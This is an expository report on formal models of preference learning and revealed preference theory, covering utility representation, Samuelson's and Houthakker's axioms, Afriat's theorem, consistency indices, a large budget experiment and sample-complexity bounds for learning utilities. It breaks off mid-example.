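# Formal Models of Preference Learning and What They Assume About Revealed Preferences

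## What is a preference, and what can be observed of it?

Preference learning means inferring what a person or other agent prefers from a record of what they did or said, such as the goods they bought, the films they rated, the search results they clicked, or which of two options they chose. Since the 1930s, economists have studied what consumers' purchases show about their tastes, which they call revealed preference analysis. Computer scientists took up the subject much later. In *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe the computer science branch as "inducing predictive preference models from empirical data". Online shops and search engines use such models, as do developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

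All this work uses a preference relation, which describes the chooser's attitude to the alternatives, a utility function, which represents that attitude with numbers, and a choice function, which describes behaviour. Only behaviour is recorded. In *Choice theory*, Vartiainen takes the strict view that nothing else about an agent is observable even in principle, and adds that observations mean nothing without a model. Inferring a preference from recorded behaviour therefore always requires assumptions, and the formal models differ mainly in which ones they make.

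### The preference relation

An alternative is anything a chooser can prefer or choose, such as a good, a lottery, a document or a course of action. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a preference as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, the chooser ticks "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x" or "I regard them as equally desirable". The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for the chooser, and the preference relation is the set of all pairs (x, y) for which this holds. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold. The questionnaire doesn't allow answers such as "I love x and hate y", so the relation records how the chooser orders the alternatives but not how strongly they feel about them.

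Economists impose two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options x and y, so that x ≽ y, y ≽ x, or both. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness is a stronger demand than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't need to rank the other four. Some comparisons may also have no answer, such as whether you would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. This matters for data because people will usually give an answer if a form requires one, and that answer looks the same as one from someone with a settled view.

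Transitivity has attracted more argument. Its best-known defence is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a collector prefers stamp 1 to stamp 2, stamp 2 to stamp 3, and stamp 3 to stamp 1. She owns stamp 1. A dealer offers her stamp 3 in exchange for stamp 1 and 10 cents, and she accepts. For another 10 cents each time, she then swaps stamp 3 for stamp 2, and stamp 2 for stamp 1. She has her original stamp back but has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can start again. The argument works only if she is willing to pay for each swap however much she has already paid, which a critic can deny.

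Transitivity can fail for indifference. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she prefers the first cup to the last. Sensible procedures can also produce cycles of strict preference. Suppose a traveller ranks three hotels by price (A, B, C), by comfort (B, C, A) and by location (C, A, B), and prefers one hotel to another if it ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria. The traveller then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

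Osborne and Rubinstein measured how often people break the condition by asking visitors to a website 36 questions, each a comparison of two holiday packages from a set of nine. Of roughly 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible triples, and the average was 9.5. They call the questionnaire "long and exhausting" and offer it as proof that it is easy to design an environment in which people break the condition, so the other 85% is a poor guide to how often shoppers choose inconsistently.

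A quarter of the participants made intransitive comparisons among three weekend packages in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Nearly everyone called those two equally good, but some compared them differently with the third, which had better food, a slightly worse hotel and a lower price. They were reacting to the descriptions, so a modeller has to decide what counts as "the same alternative" before calling a chooser inconsistent.

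### Utility functions, and what their numbers mean

A utility function u assigns a number to each alternative. It represents a preference relation ≽ when x ≽ y holds exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y). On a finite set of alternatives, a utility function can represent a relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Any relation that a utility function represents has both properties because ≥ on numbers has them. For the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein construct a utility function by assigning 1 to the worst alternatives, removing them, assigning 2 to the worst of the rest, and repeating until none remain. Each step is possible because a nonempty finite set always has a worst member under a complete and transitive relation.

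Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The worst seat, at the right-hand end of the front row, is numbered 1, its neighbour 2, and the best seat, at the left-hand end of the back row, 2,000. The formula 50r − c + 1 gives every seat's number, where r is the row counted from the front and c is the column counted from the left. The visitor behaves as if she were using a formula, even if she has never thought of one.

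Infinite sets need more. Take all points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and a chooser who looks at the first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. This "lexicographic" preference is complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents it. If one did, then for every value x the point (x, 1) would have a higher utility than (x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction. Gaps for different values of x do not overlap, so each x would have a fraction of its own. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry extends the failure to finite sets. That is a slip, as the construction above shows.)

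The economist Gérard Debreu, who published this counterexample in 1954, also supplied the condition that rules it out. His theorem states, roughly, that a complete and transitive preference has a continuous utility function if the preference is continuous and the space of alternatives is well behaved, as the space of quantities of finitely many goods is. Continuity means that if a sequence of alternatives, each at least as good as y, converges to a limit, the limit is also at least as good as y, and likewise for "at most as good". The lexicographic chooser's preference is not continuous. She prefers every alternative in the sequence (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0), and so on to (0.5, 1), but she ranks the limit (0.5, 0) below (0.5, 1). The theorem matters in practice because much of machine learning describes alternatives by continuous features. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices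 with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) cites it as the foundation for learning a utility function.

The numbers carry less information than they seem to. Any increasing transformation of a utility function, meaning any rule that always turns larger numbers into larger numbers, represents the same preference. Here are three utility functions for a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C:

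| Utility function | A | B | C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u cubed | 27 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| square root of u | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

All three rows encode the same order. The gaps are equal in the first row, while the step from A to B is much larger than the step from B to C in the second and smaller in the third. Whether the chooser prefers A to B more strongly than B to C therefore has no answer here. Utility of this kind is called ordinal. Vilfredo Pareto pressed economists to adopt it in the early twentieth century, arguing that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* similarly observes that people will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would bring them, but can say whether they would prefer a banana to an apple.

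Cardinal utility, in which gaps do mean something, needs richer data. The standard route, which Ramsey opened and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, goes through lotteries. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and offer the chooser either B for certain or a lottery that pays A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, and if she ranks lotteries by their average utility, then u(B) = 0.7. The gap from A to B is now 0.3 and the gap from B to C is 0.7. One may still shift all the numbers or multiply them by a positive constant, but the ratio of the gaps stays at 3 to 7. The price is an extra assumption about how she treats risk. Without lotteries or some substitute for them, gaps between utilities carry no meaning yet. (Models with random noise in the utility provide one such substitute.)

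### From preferences to records of choice

A menu is the set of alternatives available in a given choice. A choice function c gives, for each menu M, the alternatives c(M) that the chooser takes from it. A preference relation generates a choice function by selecting from every menu the alternatives that are at least as good as everything else there. Whether one can infer from choices a preference that would explain them depends on conditions known as the revealed preference axioms.

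The rule may select several alternatives from one menu, and Benavoli and Azzimonti distinguish two readings of this. On the traditional reading, the selected alternatives are tied for best. On a more general reading, the chooser cannot compare them and has only rejected alternatives that are clearly worse than something else on the menu. A shopper who leaves two jackets in the basket may like them equally or may not know how to weigh warmth against looks.

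No one ever sees a whole choice function outside a small experiment. Ten alternatives make 1,013 menus with at least two members, and a real record covers a handful of them, often with only one selection from each. What the record contains depends on how somebody collected it:

| Kind of data | What the record contains | What a modeller typically adds to read a preference from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases at given prices | The goods bought, the prices, the total spent | The buyer could have had anything else that cost no more |
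| Choices from menus | The menu and the alternative taken | The chooser noticed everything on the menu |
| Pairwise comparisons | The winner of each pair | A forced answer still reflects a preference |
| Rankings | Several alternatives in order | The chooser took as much care over the bottom as over the top |
| Ratings | A grade for each alternative | A grade keeps its meaning from one occasion to the next |
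| Clicks | The items shown and the items clicked | A clicked item is better than the unclicked items near it |
| Demonstrations | A sequence of actions | The actions serve the chooser's ends, given what the chooser believes |

The assumption about clicks in the third column is the one Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier report for search engines. The modeller infers a comparison by assuming that the user preferred the clicked page to a skipped neighbour, although the user never stated that preference. The tutorial *Preference Learning* (Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, 2012) sorts such data along several lines, including absolute (a grade for one item) versus relative (one item against another) and explicit versus implicit feedback. Ranking models also differ in whether the learner has to order objects, labels or graded instances.

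Stated preferences are what people report when asked, through ratings, survey rankings or answers to "which would you rather have?". Observed preferences, which economists call revealed preferences, are what a modeller infers from behaviour such as purchases, clicks and demonstrations. A comparison between options counts as observed if the respondent receives the option they choose, and as stated if they don't. Researchers can ask about options that nobody will ever offer, but respondents usually lose nothing by answering carelessly. Buyers have money at stake, though their purchases cover only what was for sale.

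In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Economists adopted his methods but mostly not his definition. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, as the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* recounts. His objection seems right for this report's purposes. If "prefers A" just meant "took A", a slip of the hand would be a preference, and there would be nothing for a learner to get wrong.

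### Ninety comparisons and four questions

Suppose someone has recorded 90 pairwise comparisons of three alternatives, 30 for each pair, with no ties:

| Menu | Result |
|---|---|
| A or B | A 20, B 10 |
| B or C | B 20, C 10 |
| A or C | A 24, C 6 |

The order A, B, C agrees with 64 of the 90 answers and conflicts with 26. The record includes no choices from all three options at once. How we interpret these counts in a model depends on our answers to four questions.

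1. Who picks the menus? Here each pair came up exactly 30 times, so someone other than the chooser probably fixed the design. In a shop, prices and the buyer's budget fix the menu. On a website the operator's own ranking decides what users see, and a click on the top result is partly a record of that ranking. If A had appeared mostly beside weak rivals, its total number of wins would flatter it.

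2. Does the chooser always take the best alternative? One person with fixed, strict preferences who always did so could not have chosen A over B 20 times and B over A 10 times. Indifference between all three would permit these counts, but it would permit any others as well, so that escape explains nothing.

3. Where does inconsistency come from? Benavoli and Azzimonti name random noise in the utility, a limit to how small a difference the chooser can discern, and several utilities that conflict. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz characterise the usual stance in machine learning as "fixed preferences but noisy data", which turns the 10 choices of B over A into errors. If instead A is cheaper and B more comfortable, and the chooser's priorities shift from day to day, none of the 10 need be an error.

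4. Does one preference lie behind the data, or do several? Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook, treats differences within a population as a key limitation of the field's standard simplifying assumption about choice.

That last question is open for the 90 comparisons, because the record does not identify who made them. If one person answered 90 times, the two-thirds share for A over B shows that she wavers, and it predicts how likely she is to choose A the next time she sees that pair. If 90 people answered once each, nobody contradicted themselves. Each of them may have a complete and transitive preference and have followed it perfectly, and two-thirds is the share of the 30 people shown A and B who chose A. Some models treat such data as one person's repeated choices, some treat it as single choices by many people, and a few use the same formula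 for both.

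## When do choices reveal a consistent preference?

Samuelson's 1938 proposal included a test for consistency. He studied purchases at known prices because prices show what else the shopper could have bought for the same money. A bundle (a, b) contains a units of the first good and b units of the second. If a shopper buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, economists say that the first is revealed preferred to the second. If the other bundle would have cost less, the first is strictly revealed preferred.

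The strict version assumes that more is better. If the shopper had liked the cheaper bundle as much as the one she chose, she could have bought it instead, spent the change on a little more of each good, and been better off.

Here are two shopping trips by the same person:

| Trip | Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
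| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

On the first trip, (1, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 1), and on the second, (2, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 2). Each time, she bought two units of the more expensive good and one of the other, although the other bundle would have cost 1 less. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed preference explains both purchases.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

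Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids this kind of reversal. Economists later added two related conditions. The definitions below follow *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey of the field by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024).

| Axiom | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Weak | x is revealed preferred to y, and y is strictly revealed preferred to x |
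| Strong | A chain of different bundles, each revealed preferred to the next, leads back to its start |
| Generalised | A chain of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next, leads back to its start, and at least one link is strict |

(Samuelson's own version was slightly stricter than the first row, since it left no room for ties.)

Samuelson left open whether his axiom catches every inconsistency. With two goods it does: any purchases that pass the weak axiom also pass the generalised one. With three goods it doesn't. Suppose a shopper buys one unit of a drink on each of three days:

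| Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of cocoa | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Tea |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Coffee |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Cocoa |

Suppose a shopper spends 2 on a drink each day for three days. She buys tea when coffee is cheaper, then coffee when cocoa is cheaper, then cocoa when tea is cheaper. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because the third drink costs 3 each day, and choosing a drink over one that costs more than she spends doesn't reveal a preference between them. Together, however, the purchases imply that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. In 1950 the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such cycles of any length.

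The strong axiom is too strict about ties. A shopper who likes two equally expensive bundles equally may buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday at the same prices. This violates the strong axiom, although her choices are consistent with her preferences. The generalised axiom allows it because neither bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Hal Varian gave the generalised axiom its name and present form in 1982, recasting a condition that the economist Sydney Afriat had called cyclical consistency. *Recovering utility* (2023) traces the difference between the axioms to what one requires of an explanation of the purchases. The strong axiom is the right test if each purchase must be better than everything else the buyer could afford, and the generalised axiom is the right test if ties are allowed.

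### Afriat's theorem

A preference or utility function rationalises a set of choices if every observed choice is best, or tied for best, under it. Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better satisfies the generalised axiom, because utility around a forbidden chain would have to fall at least once and never rise, yet end where it began, which is impossible.

Surprisingly, the converse also holds. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, built a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists usually date the theorem to 1967, when the paper appeared in a journal. Earlier work had mostly started from a whole demand function, a rule that gives the purchase at every possible price. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024) point out in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* that knowing such a rule would require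 an infinite amount of data.

Let xᵗ be the bundle bought on trip t at prices pᵗ, and let pᵗ·x be the cost of a bundle x at those prices. For any finite list of purchases, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference that is never sated rationalises the purchases. (Technically, every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.)
2. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
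3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of trips s and t, uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).
4. A continuous, concave utility function that increases in every good rationalises the purchases.

The third statement contains the Afriat inequalities. We can read uᵗ as the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λᵗ as the utility of an extra unit of money on that trip. The inequality then says that the other bundle's utility can exceed uᵗ by at most its extra cost on trip t multiplied by λᵗ. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes this as fitting the data to the first-order conditions of an optimum, under which a buyer cannot gain by moving a little money between goods.

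For the shopper who kept buying the more expensive good, the bundle she chose on the other trip always cost 1 less than the one she took. The inequalities are therefore u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ², where the superscripts label the trips. Adding them gives λ¹ + λ² ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ¹ and λ² must both be positive.

If she swaps the purchases, she buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). She spends 4 each time and the other bundle would have cost 5, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other. The inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ². Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them.

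To see how a utility function comes out of such numbers, add a third trip to the consistent pair. At prices (1, 1) she buys (2, 2) for 4, when either of the other bundles would have cost 3. The recipe that Dziewulski and colleagues use works from the top down:

1. Start with the purchases to which no other purchase is revealed preferred. Here that is (2, 2) alone. Give it u = 0 and λ = 1.
2. Give the purchases on the next level a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities of those above. On the third trip (2, 1) and (1, 2) each cost 1 less than (2, 2), so each gets u = 0 − 1 = −1.
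3. Make λ on the lower level large enough to satisfy the inequalities that run upwards. On its own trip, (2, 1) cost 2 less than (2, 2) would have. With λ = 1 the limit on the utility of (2, 2) is −1 + 2 = 1, and its actual utility of 0 is within that. The same holds for (1, 2).

Each trip now supplies a formula, uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ), and the utility of any bundle is the smallest of the three results:

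U(a, b) = the smallest of a + b − 4, a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5.

This gives 0 to (2, 2) and −1 to each of the other two. It rationalises the purchases because any bundle that cost no more than xᵗ on trip t scores at most uᵗ in that trip's formula, and so at most uᵗ overall. xᵗ itself scores exactly uᵗ, since the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other trip's formula gives it a lower score.

This function is one of many that fit the purchases. For the two consistent trips without the third, u¹ = 0 and u² = 0.5 also satisfy the inequalities, as do u¹ = 0.5 and u² = 0, so the purchases don't show which of (2, 1) and (1, 2) she likes better. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that if no chain of revealed preference runs from x to y, then some preference that fits the data ranks y strictly above x. The chains contain everything the purchases prove about how she ranks the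 bundles she bought. This is one reason why explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones, a point Zadimoghaddam and Roth stress in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2018).

Checking the axiom is quick even for long lists, because the inequalities form a linear programme. More specific hypotheses can be much harder to check. Economists often assume weak separability, which means, for example, that someone's ranking of foods doesn't depend on what clothes they own. Gauthier and colleagues report that testing exactly whether a list of purchases satisfies this property is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their alternative runs quickly but has a small, controlled chance of giving the wrong answer.

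### What a single choice leaves open

A purchase shows that the buyer was willing to take one bundle, but not whether she would have been equally happy with another. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, call this partial observability. It means that total indifference rationalises any behaviour, since every option is then tied for best. A researcher who wants choices to be able to contradict a theory must first restrict which preferences count as explanations.

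For purchases, the restriction is that people prefer more to less. This rules out total indifference, and it means that buying one bundle when another was cheaper is evidence of a strict preference for the bundle bought. The generalised axiom's testing power comes entirely from this restriction.

Partial observability also explains why ordinary purchases cannot be used to test whether utility is concave. Under a concave utility function, the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities, which is the usual way to model a taste for variety. The theorem shows that if any preference for more over less fits the data, a concave utility function fits too.

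Two buyers with different preferences can make identical purchases forever. Suppose the first buyer's utility is a² + b², where a and b are the quantities of two goods. She prefers extremes to mixtures, such as (4, 0) to (2, 2), and spends her whole budget on the cheaper good. The second buyer has the concave utility a + b, so she cares only about the total number of units and also spends everything on the cheaper good. When prices are equal, the first buyer still buys only one of the goods. The second is indifferent between all ways of spending her budget, so she may make the same choice.

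Direct comparisons could distinguish concave utility functions from non-concave ones. Someone who takes (4, 0) over (2.1, 2.1) and also takes (0, 4) over (2.1, 2.1) cannot have a concave utility function that increases in both goods. But a shopper who faces a fixed price per unit never has to choose between only two such bundles. Concavity is untestable in that setting because the budget line is straight, though some other properties, such as smoothness, can still be tested. For example, if a shopper buys (1, 1) both at prices (1, 2) and at prices (2, 1), no smooth utility function can explain her choices, because her indifference curve must have a kink at that point.

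The restriction to "more is better" can also mislead when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). She bought the more expensive good both times, which violates the generalised axiom. But her choices were optimal if she cares only about the number of units and has no use for change, since a budget of 3 buys only one unit in either case. The axiom becomes valid again if she can spend the change on something divisible, which people nearly always can.

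The 90 pairwise comparisons of A, B and C involve no prices, so choosing A over B shows only that A ≽ B. In every pair, each option was chosen over the other at least once. If one person made all the choices without error, only indifference among all three options could therefore rationalise the record.

Small payments would let the test detect contradictions even when a person is nearly indifferent between A and B. Suppose half of the questions about A and B had added ten cents to A, and the other half had added ten cents to B. Someone who once chose B over A plus ten cents, and once chose A over B plus ten cents, has contradicted herself. This works because the payment gives each alternative a close neighbour that is certainly better. Chambers and colleagues use a general version of this condition, called local strictness: whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives very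 near x and y of which the first is strictly better. A, B and C on their own have no near neighbours, so they cannot satisfy the condition.

### Measuring how inconsistent a chooser is

The axioms are pass-or-fail, and one inconsistent choice in a long record is enough to fail. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a score, now known as the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as turned down only if it cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, starting with those where the rejected bundle would have saved the buyer little. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains.

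For the shopper who bought the more expensive good, each rejected bundle cost 4 and she spent 5, a ratio of 0.8. At any e above 0.8, her two strict preferences contradict each other. At e = 0.8, each reduced budget is exactly 4, just enough to buy the other bundle, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, which means her budgets must shrink by 20% before her choices are consistent.

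A weakness of the index is that when two purchases have unequal savings, the score reflects only the smaller saving, because breaking one link is enough to break a cycle. In the extreme case, a chooser can score a perfect 1 and still fail the axiom (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Suppose she buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 0) would have cost the same. Later she buys (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) for 4, when (1, 1) would have cost 3. These choices violate the axiom, but any e below 1 removes the first link, so her score is 1 even though she could have spent a quarter less on the second trip.

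Other scores measure the same mistake differently. One version of the money pump, illustrated earlier by the stamp collector, adds up what a trader could extract. The trader buys (1, 2) where it costs 4 and sells it to our shopper where it costs 5, then does the same with (2, 1), for a total profit of 2. Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks's score is the size of the largest consistent subset of choices. It also works for the 90 comparisons if we require strict preferences. The order A, B, C fits 64 of them, and no other order fits more because this one matches the majority choice on every pair. The record is therefore 71% consistent under strict preferences, and 100% consistent if indifference is allowed.

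### Would a random chooser pass?

Passing a consistency test means little if almost anybody would pass it. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars suggested measuring a test's power by applying it to simulated consumers who choose at random from each budget line. The power is the share of these consumers who violate the axiom being tested.

The two-trip test above is weak. Suppose a random chooser spends 5 on each trip. The first budget line runs from (5, 0) to (0, 2.5), and a bundle on it would have cost less than 5 on the second trip only if it has less than 5/3 units of the first good, which is true of a third of the line. By symmetry, a third of the second line would have cost less than 5 on the first trip. The choices violate the test only if both bundles fall in those thirds, which happens with probability 1/9, so eight in nine random choosers pass.

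More shopping trips make it easier to detect inconsistent choices, since 25 budgets give 300 pairs of choices that might conflict, but the budgets also have to cross. If prices stay the same while a household's income rises, each budget lies inside the next. No bundle bought on the larger budget was affordable on the smaller one, so the test cannot detect inconsistency, however many years of data there are.

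The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If someone compares A with B, B with C, and A with C once each, and ties are ruled out, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles. Someone who chose each answer by tossing a coin would therefore pass as consistent three times out of four.

### A budget experiment with 1,182 people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), the best-known large study of this kind, recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a straight line on a graph and clicked a spot on it to divide points between a blue and a red account. For example, one line in the instructions offered both 20 points in blue with 41 in red and 55.4 in blue with 17.6 in red. The slope of the line was the price of blue points in terms of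 red ones. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer paid out one randomly chosen round at one euro for every four points.

The computer drew every line at random, so the budgets crossed often. Choi and colleagues ran Bronars's check with 25,000 simulated random choosers, and every one of them violated the generalised axiom. Here is how people compared with them:

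| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| No violation at all | 22.8% | 0% |
| Index above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |

An average of 0.881 means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. Varian suggested 0.95 as the threshold for being close enough to a utility maximiser, and 45.2% of the participants exceeded it. That threshold is a convention with no theoretical basis, and the gap between the two columns seems better evidence. Most people in the panel made some inconsistent choices, but most were also far more consistent than chance. On Houtman and Maks's measure, an average of 22.4 of a participant's 25 choices were consistent with one another.

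An earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley used the same procedure with 93 students and staff, whose consistency scores averaged 0.954 over 50 budgets. More budgets give participants more chances to choose inconsistently, so the Berkeley group's advantage over the Dutch panel is probably larger than the difference in scores. Differences within the panel were modest. Choi and colleagues found that making choices consistent required cutting older participants' budgets by 5.1 percentage points more than younger participants', and low-income participants' budgets by 3.3 points more than high-income participants'.

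They also compared the scores with household wealth. In a main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the money was associated with 18% more wealth, after adjustment for income, education, age and family structure. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across specifications. They think this suggests that the experiment captures a general ability to make decisions. The estimate hardly changed when they added further controls, which supports their interpretation, but the study cannot rule out that practice in managing money also raises the score.

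It is harder to say why people violated the axiom, because the index cannot distinguish between the possible causes. Choi and colleagues list mouse slips, arithmetic errors, simple rules of thumb, and preferences that depend on something that changed between rounds.

Consistent choices can still be bad ones. A participant who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, since her choices maximise the number of blue points. But whenever blue points were more expensive, she could have had more points at the same odds by putting everything into red. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's record with its mirror image, in which the colours are swapped in both the prices and the choices. The swap should not matter to someone who cares only about money, because the two accounts were equally likely to pay. In the combined record, any single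 round in which a participant put fewer points into the cheaper account produces a violation. The shopper who bought (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) is an example, since the two trips are mirror images of each other. The average index was 0.881 on the original records and 0.733 on the combined ones.

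## How many observed choices does it take to predict the next one?

Utility functions that fit the same past purchases can give different predictions of what a shopper will buy next. Suppose the earlier shopper, who bought (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), now has 3 to spend at prices (1, 1). If Afriat's construction gives both old bundles a utility of 0, with both λs at 1, it predicts (1.5, 1.5). Raising the utility of (1, 2) to 0.5 fits the purchases just as well but changes the prediction to (1.25, 1.75). The old purchases are consistent with any point in the middle third of the new budget line, from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and rule out the rest.

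Afriat's function has one formula for each trip, so it gets longer as the record does. Zadimoghaddam and Roth warn that functions of this kind tend to overfit, which means they match old data closely but predict new data badly. They cite Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, who showed that if any utility function explains a list of purchases, so does one that a computer can easily maximise. But some utility functions are hard to maximise. If a buyer maximises one of those, the easy function must eventually mispredict her, because otherwise it would provide a quick way to solve a hard problem.

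### What counts as a good prediction

How many purchases a learner needs to see depends on which new purchases it must predict. In the usual model, each day's prices and budget are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. The buyer chooses the best bundle she can afford under a utility function that never changes. After observing m days of purchases, the learner proposes a utility function and must predict purchases on new days, with prices and budgets drawn from the same distribution.

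The learner may mispredict purchases on at most a share ε of new days. It may exceed that error rate with probability at most δ, because the first m days may be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of samples of m days must produce a function that predicts at least 95% of new purchases. The sample complexity is the smallest m that achieves this for every possible distribution and every utility function in the class under study. Computer scientists call this framework probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

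The guarantee covers only the prices the distribution produces. If a shop has always sold tea for less than coffee, a learner can meet the target while being completely wrong about what customers would buy if coffee were cheaper.

### Why the learner has to rule something out

If the learner assumes only that more is better, no finite number of purchases is enough. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra, who brought this framework to revealed preference in *Learning from revealed preference* (2006), proved this by showing that the class of all utility functions for which more is better has infinite fat-shattering dimension.

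The fat-shattering dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. Suppose each budget in a list has a threshold, such as half a unit of the first good, and a label, "high" or "low". The class fat-shatters these budgets if, for every pattern of labels, some buyer in the class buys more than the threshold on all the "high" budgets and less on all the "low" ones, by at least some fixed margin. The dimension at that margin is the size of the largest list the class can fat-shatter. If it is infinite, there are arbitrarily long lists of budgets on which seeing half of the purchases doesn't help predict whether the others are above or below their thresholds.

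One such list keeps the prices at (1, 1) and raises the budget from 1.01 to 1.99 in steps of 0.01. These budgets are nested, so no purchases on them can violate the generalised axiom. A consistent buyer could spend nearly everything on the first good at 1.50, on the second at 1.51, and on the first again at 1.52. All 2⁹⁹ such patterns are possible, and finer steps would allow more.

Hardly anyone shops like that, and ruling out such behavior is enough to make learning possible. Beigman and Vohra proved that a finite sample suffices under what Zadimoghaddam and Roth call a bounded-jump condition. Gauthier and colleagues instead state the condition as a limit L on how fast purchases can change with income, while *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) places the limit on the valuation function.

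The number of purchases required can still be enormous. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) extends the result to purchases that respond smoothly to both prices and income. Its bound for n goods grows roughly like (L/ε)ⁿ⁺¹/ε², where ε is now the average distance between predicted and actual bundles. Halving the error multiplies the bound by about 32 with two goods and by about 8,000 with ten. This is an upper bound, so a better learning method may need fewer purchases, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee an efficient method.

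### Learning a linear utility function

Zadimoghaddam and Roth needed far fewer observed choices because they made much stronger assumptions. They assume that one unit of each good is for sale each day, in any fraction, and that the buyer's utility is v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the amount of good i she buys and vᵢ is its value to her. She ranks the goods by value per unit of money, vᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the price of good i, and buys down the list until her budget runs out, so she buys only part of at most one good.

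If she buys more of good i than of good j, then vᵢ/pᵢ must be at least vⱼ/pⱼ. The learning algorithm uses nothing else:

1. For every pair of goods, start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of infinity on the ratio vᵢ/vⱼ.
2. Whenever she buys more of i than of j, vᵢ/vⱼ is at least pᵢ/pⱼ. Raise the lower bound to pᵢ/pⱼ if it was below that.
3. Whenever she buys more of j than of i, vᵢ/vⱼ is at most pᵢ/pⱼ. Reduce the upper bound to pᵢ/pⱼ if it was above that.
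4. To predict a new purchase, choose any values whose ratios respect all the bounds, and work out what a buyer with those values would do.

Here is how it works for a buyer who values two goods at 3 and 2, which the learner doesn't know:

| Trip | Prices | Budget | She buys | What the learner knows about v₁/v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | At least 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | Between 1 and 2 |
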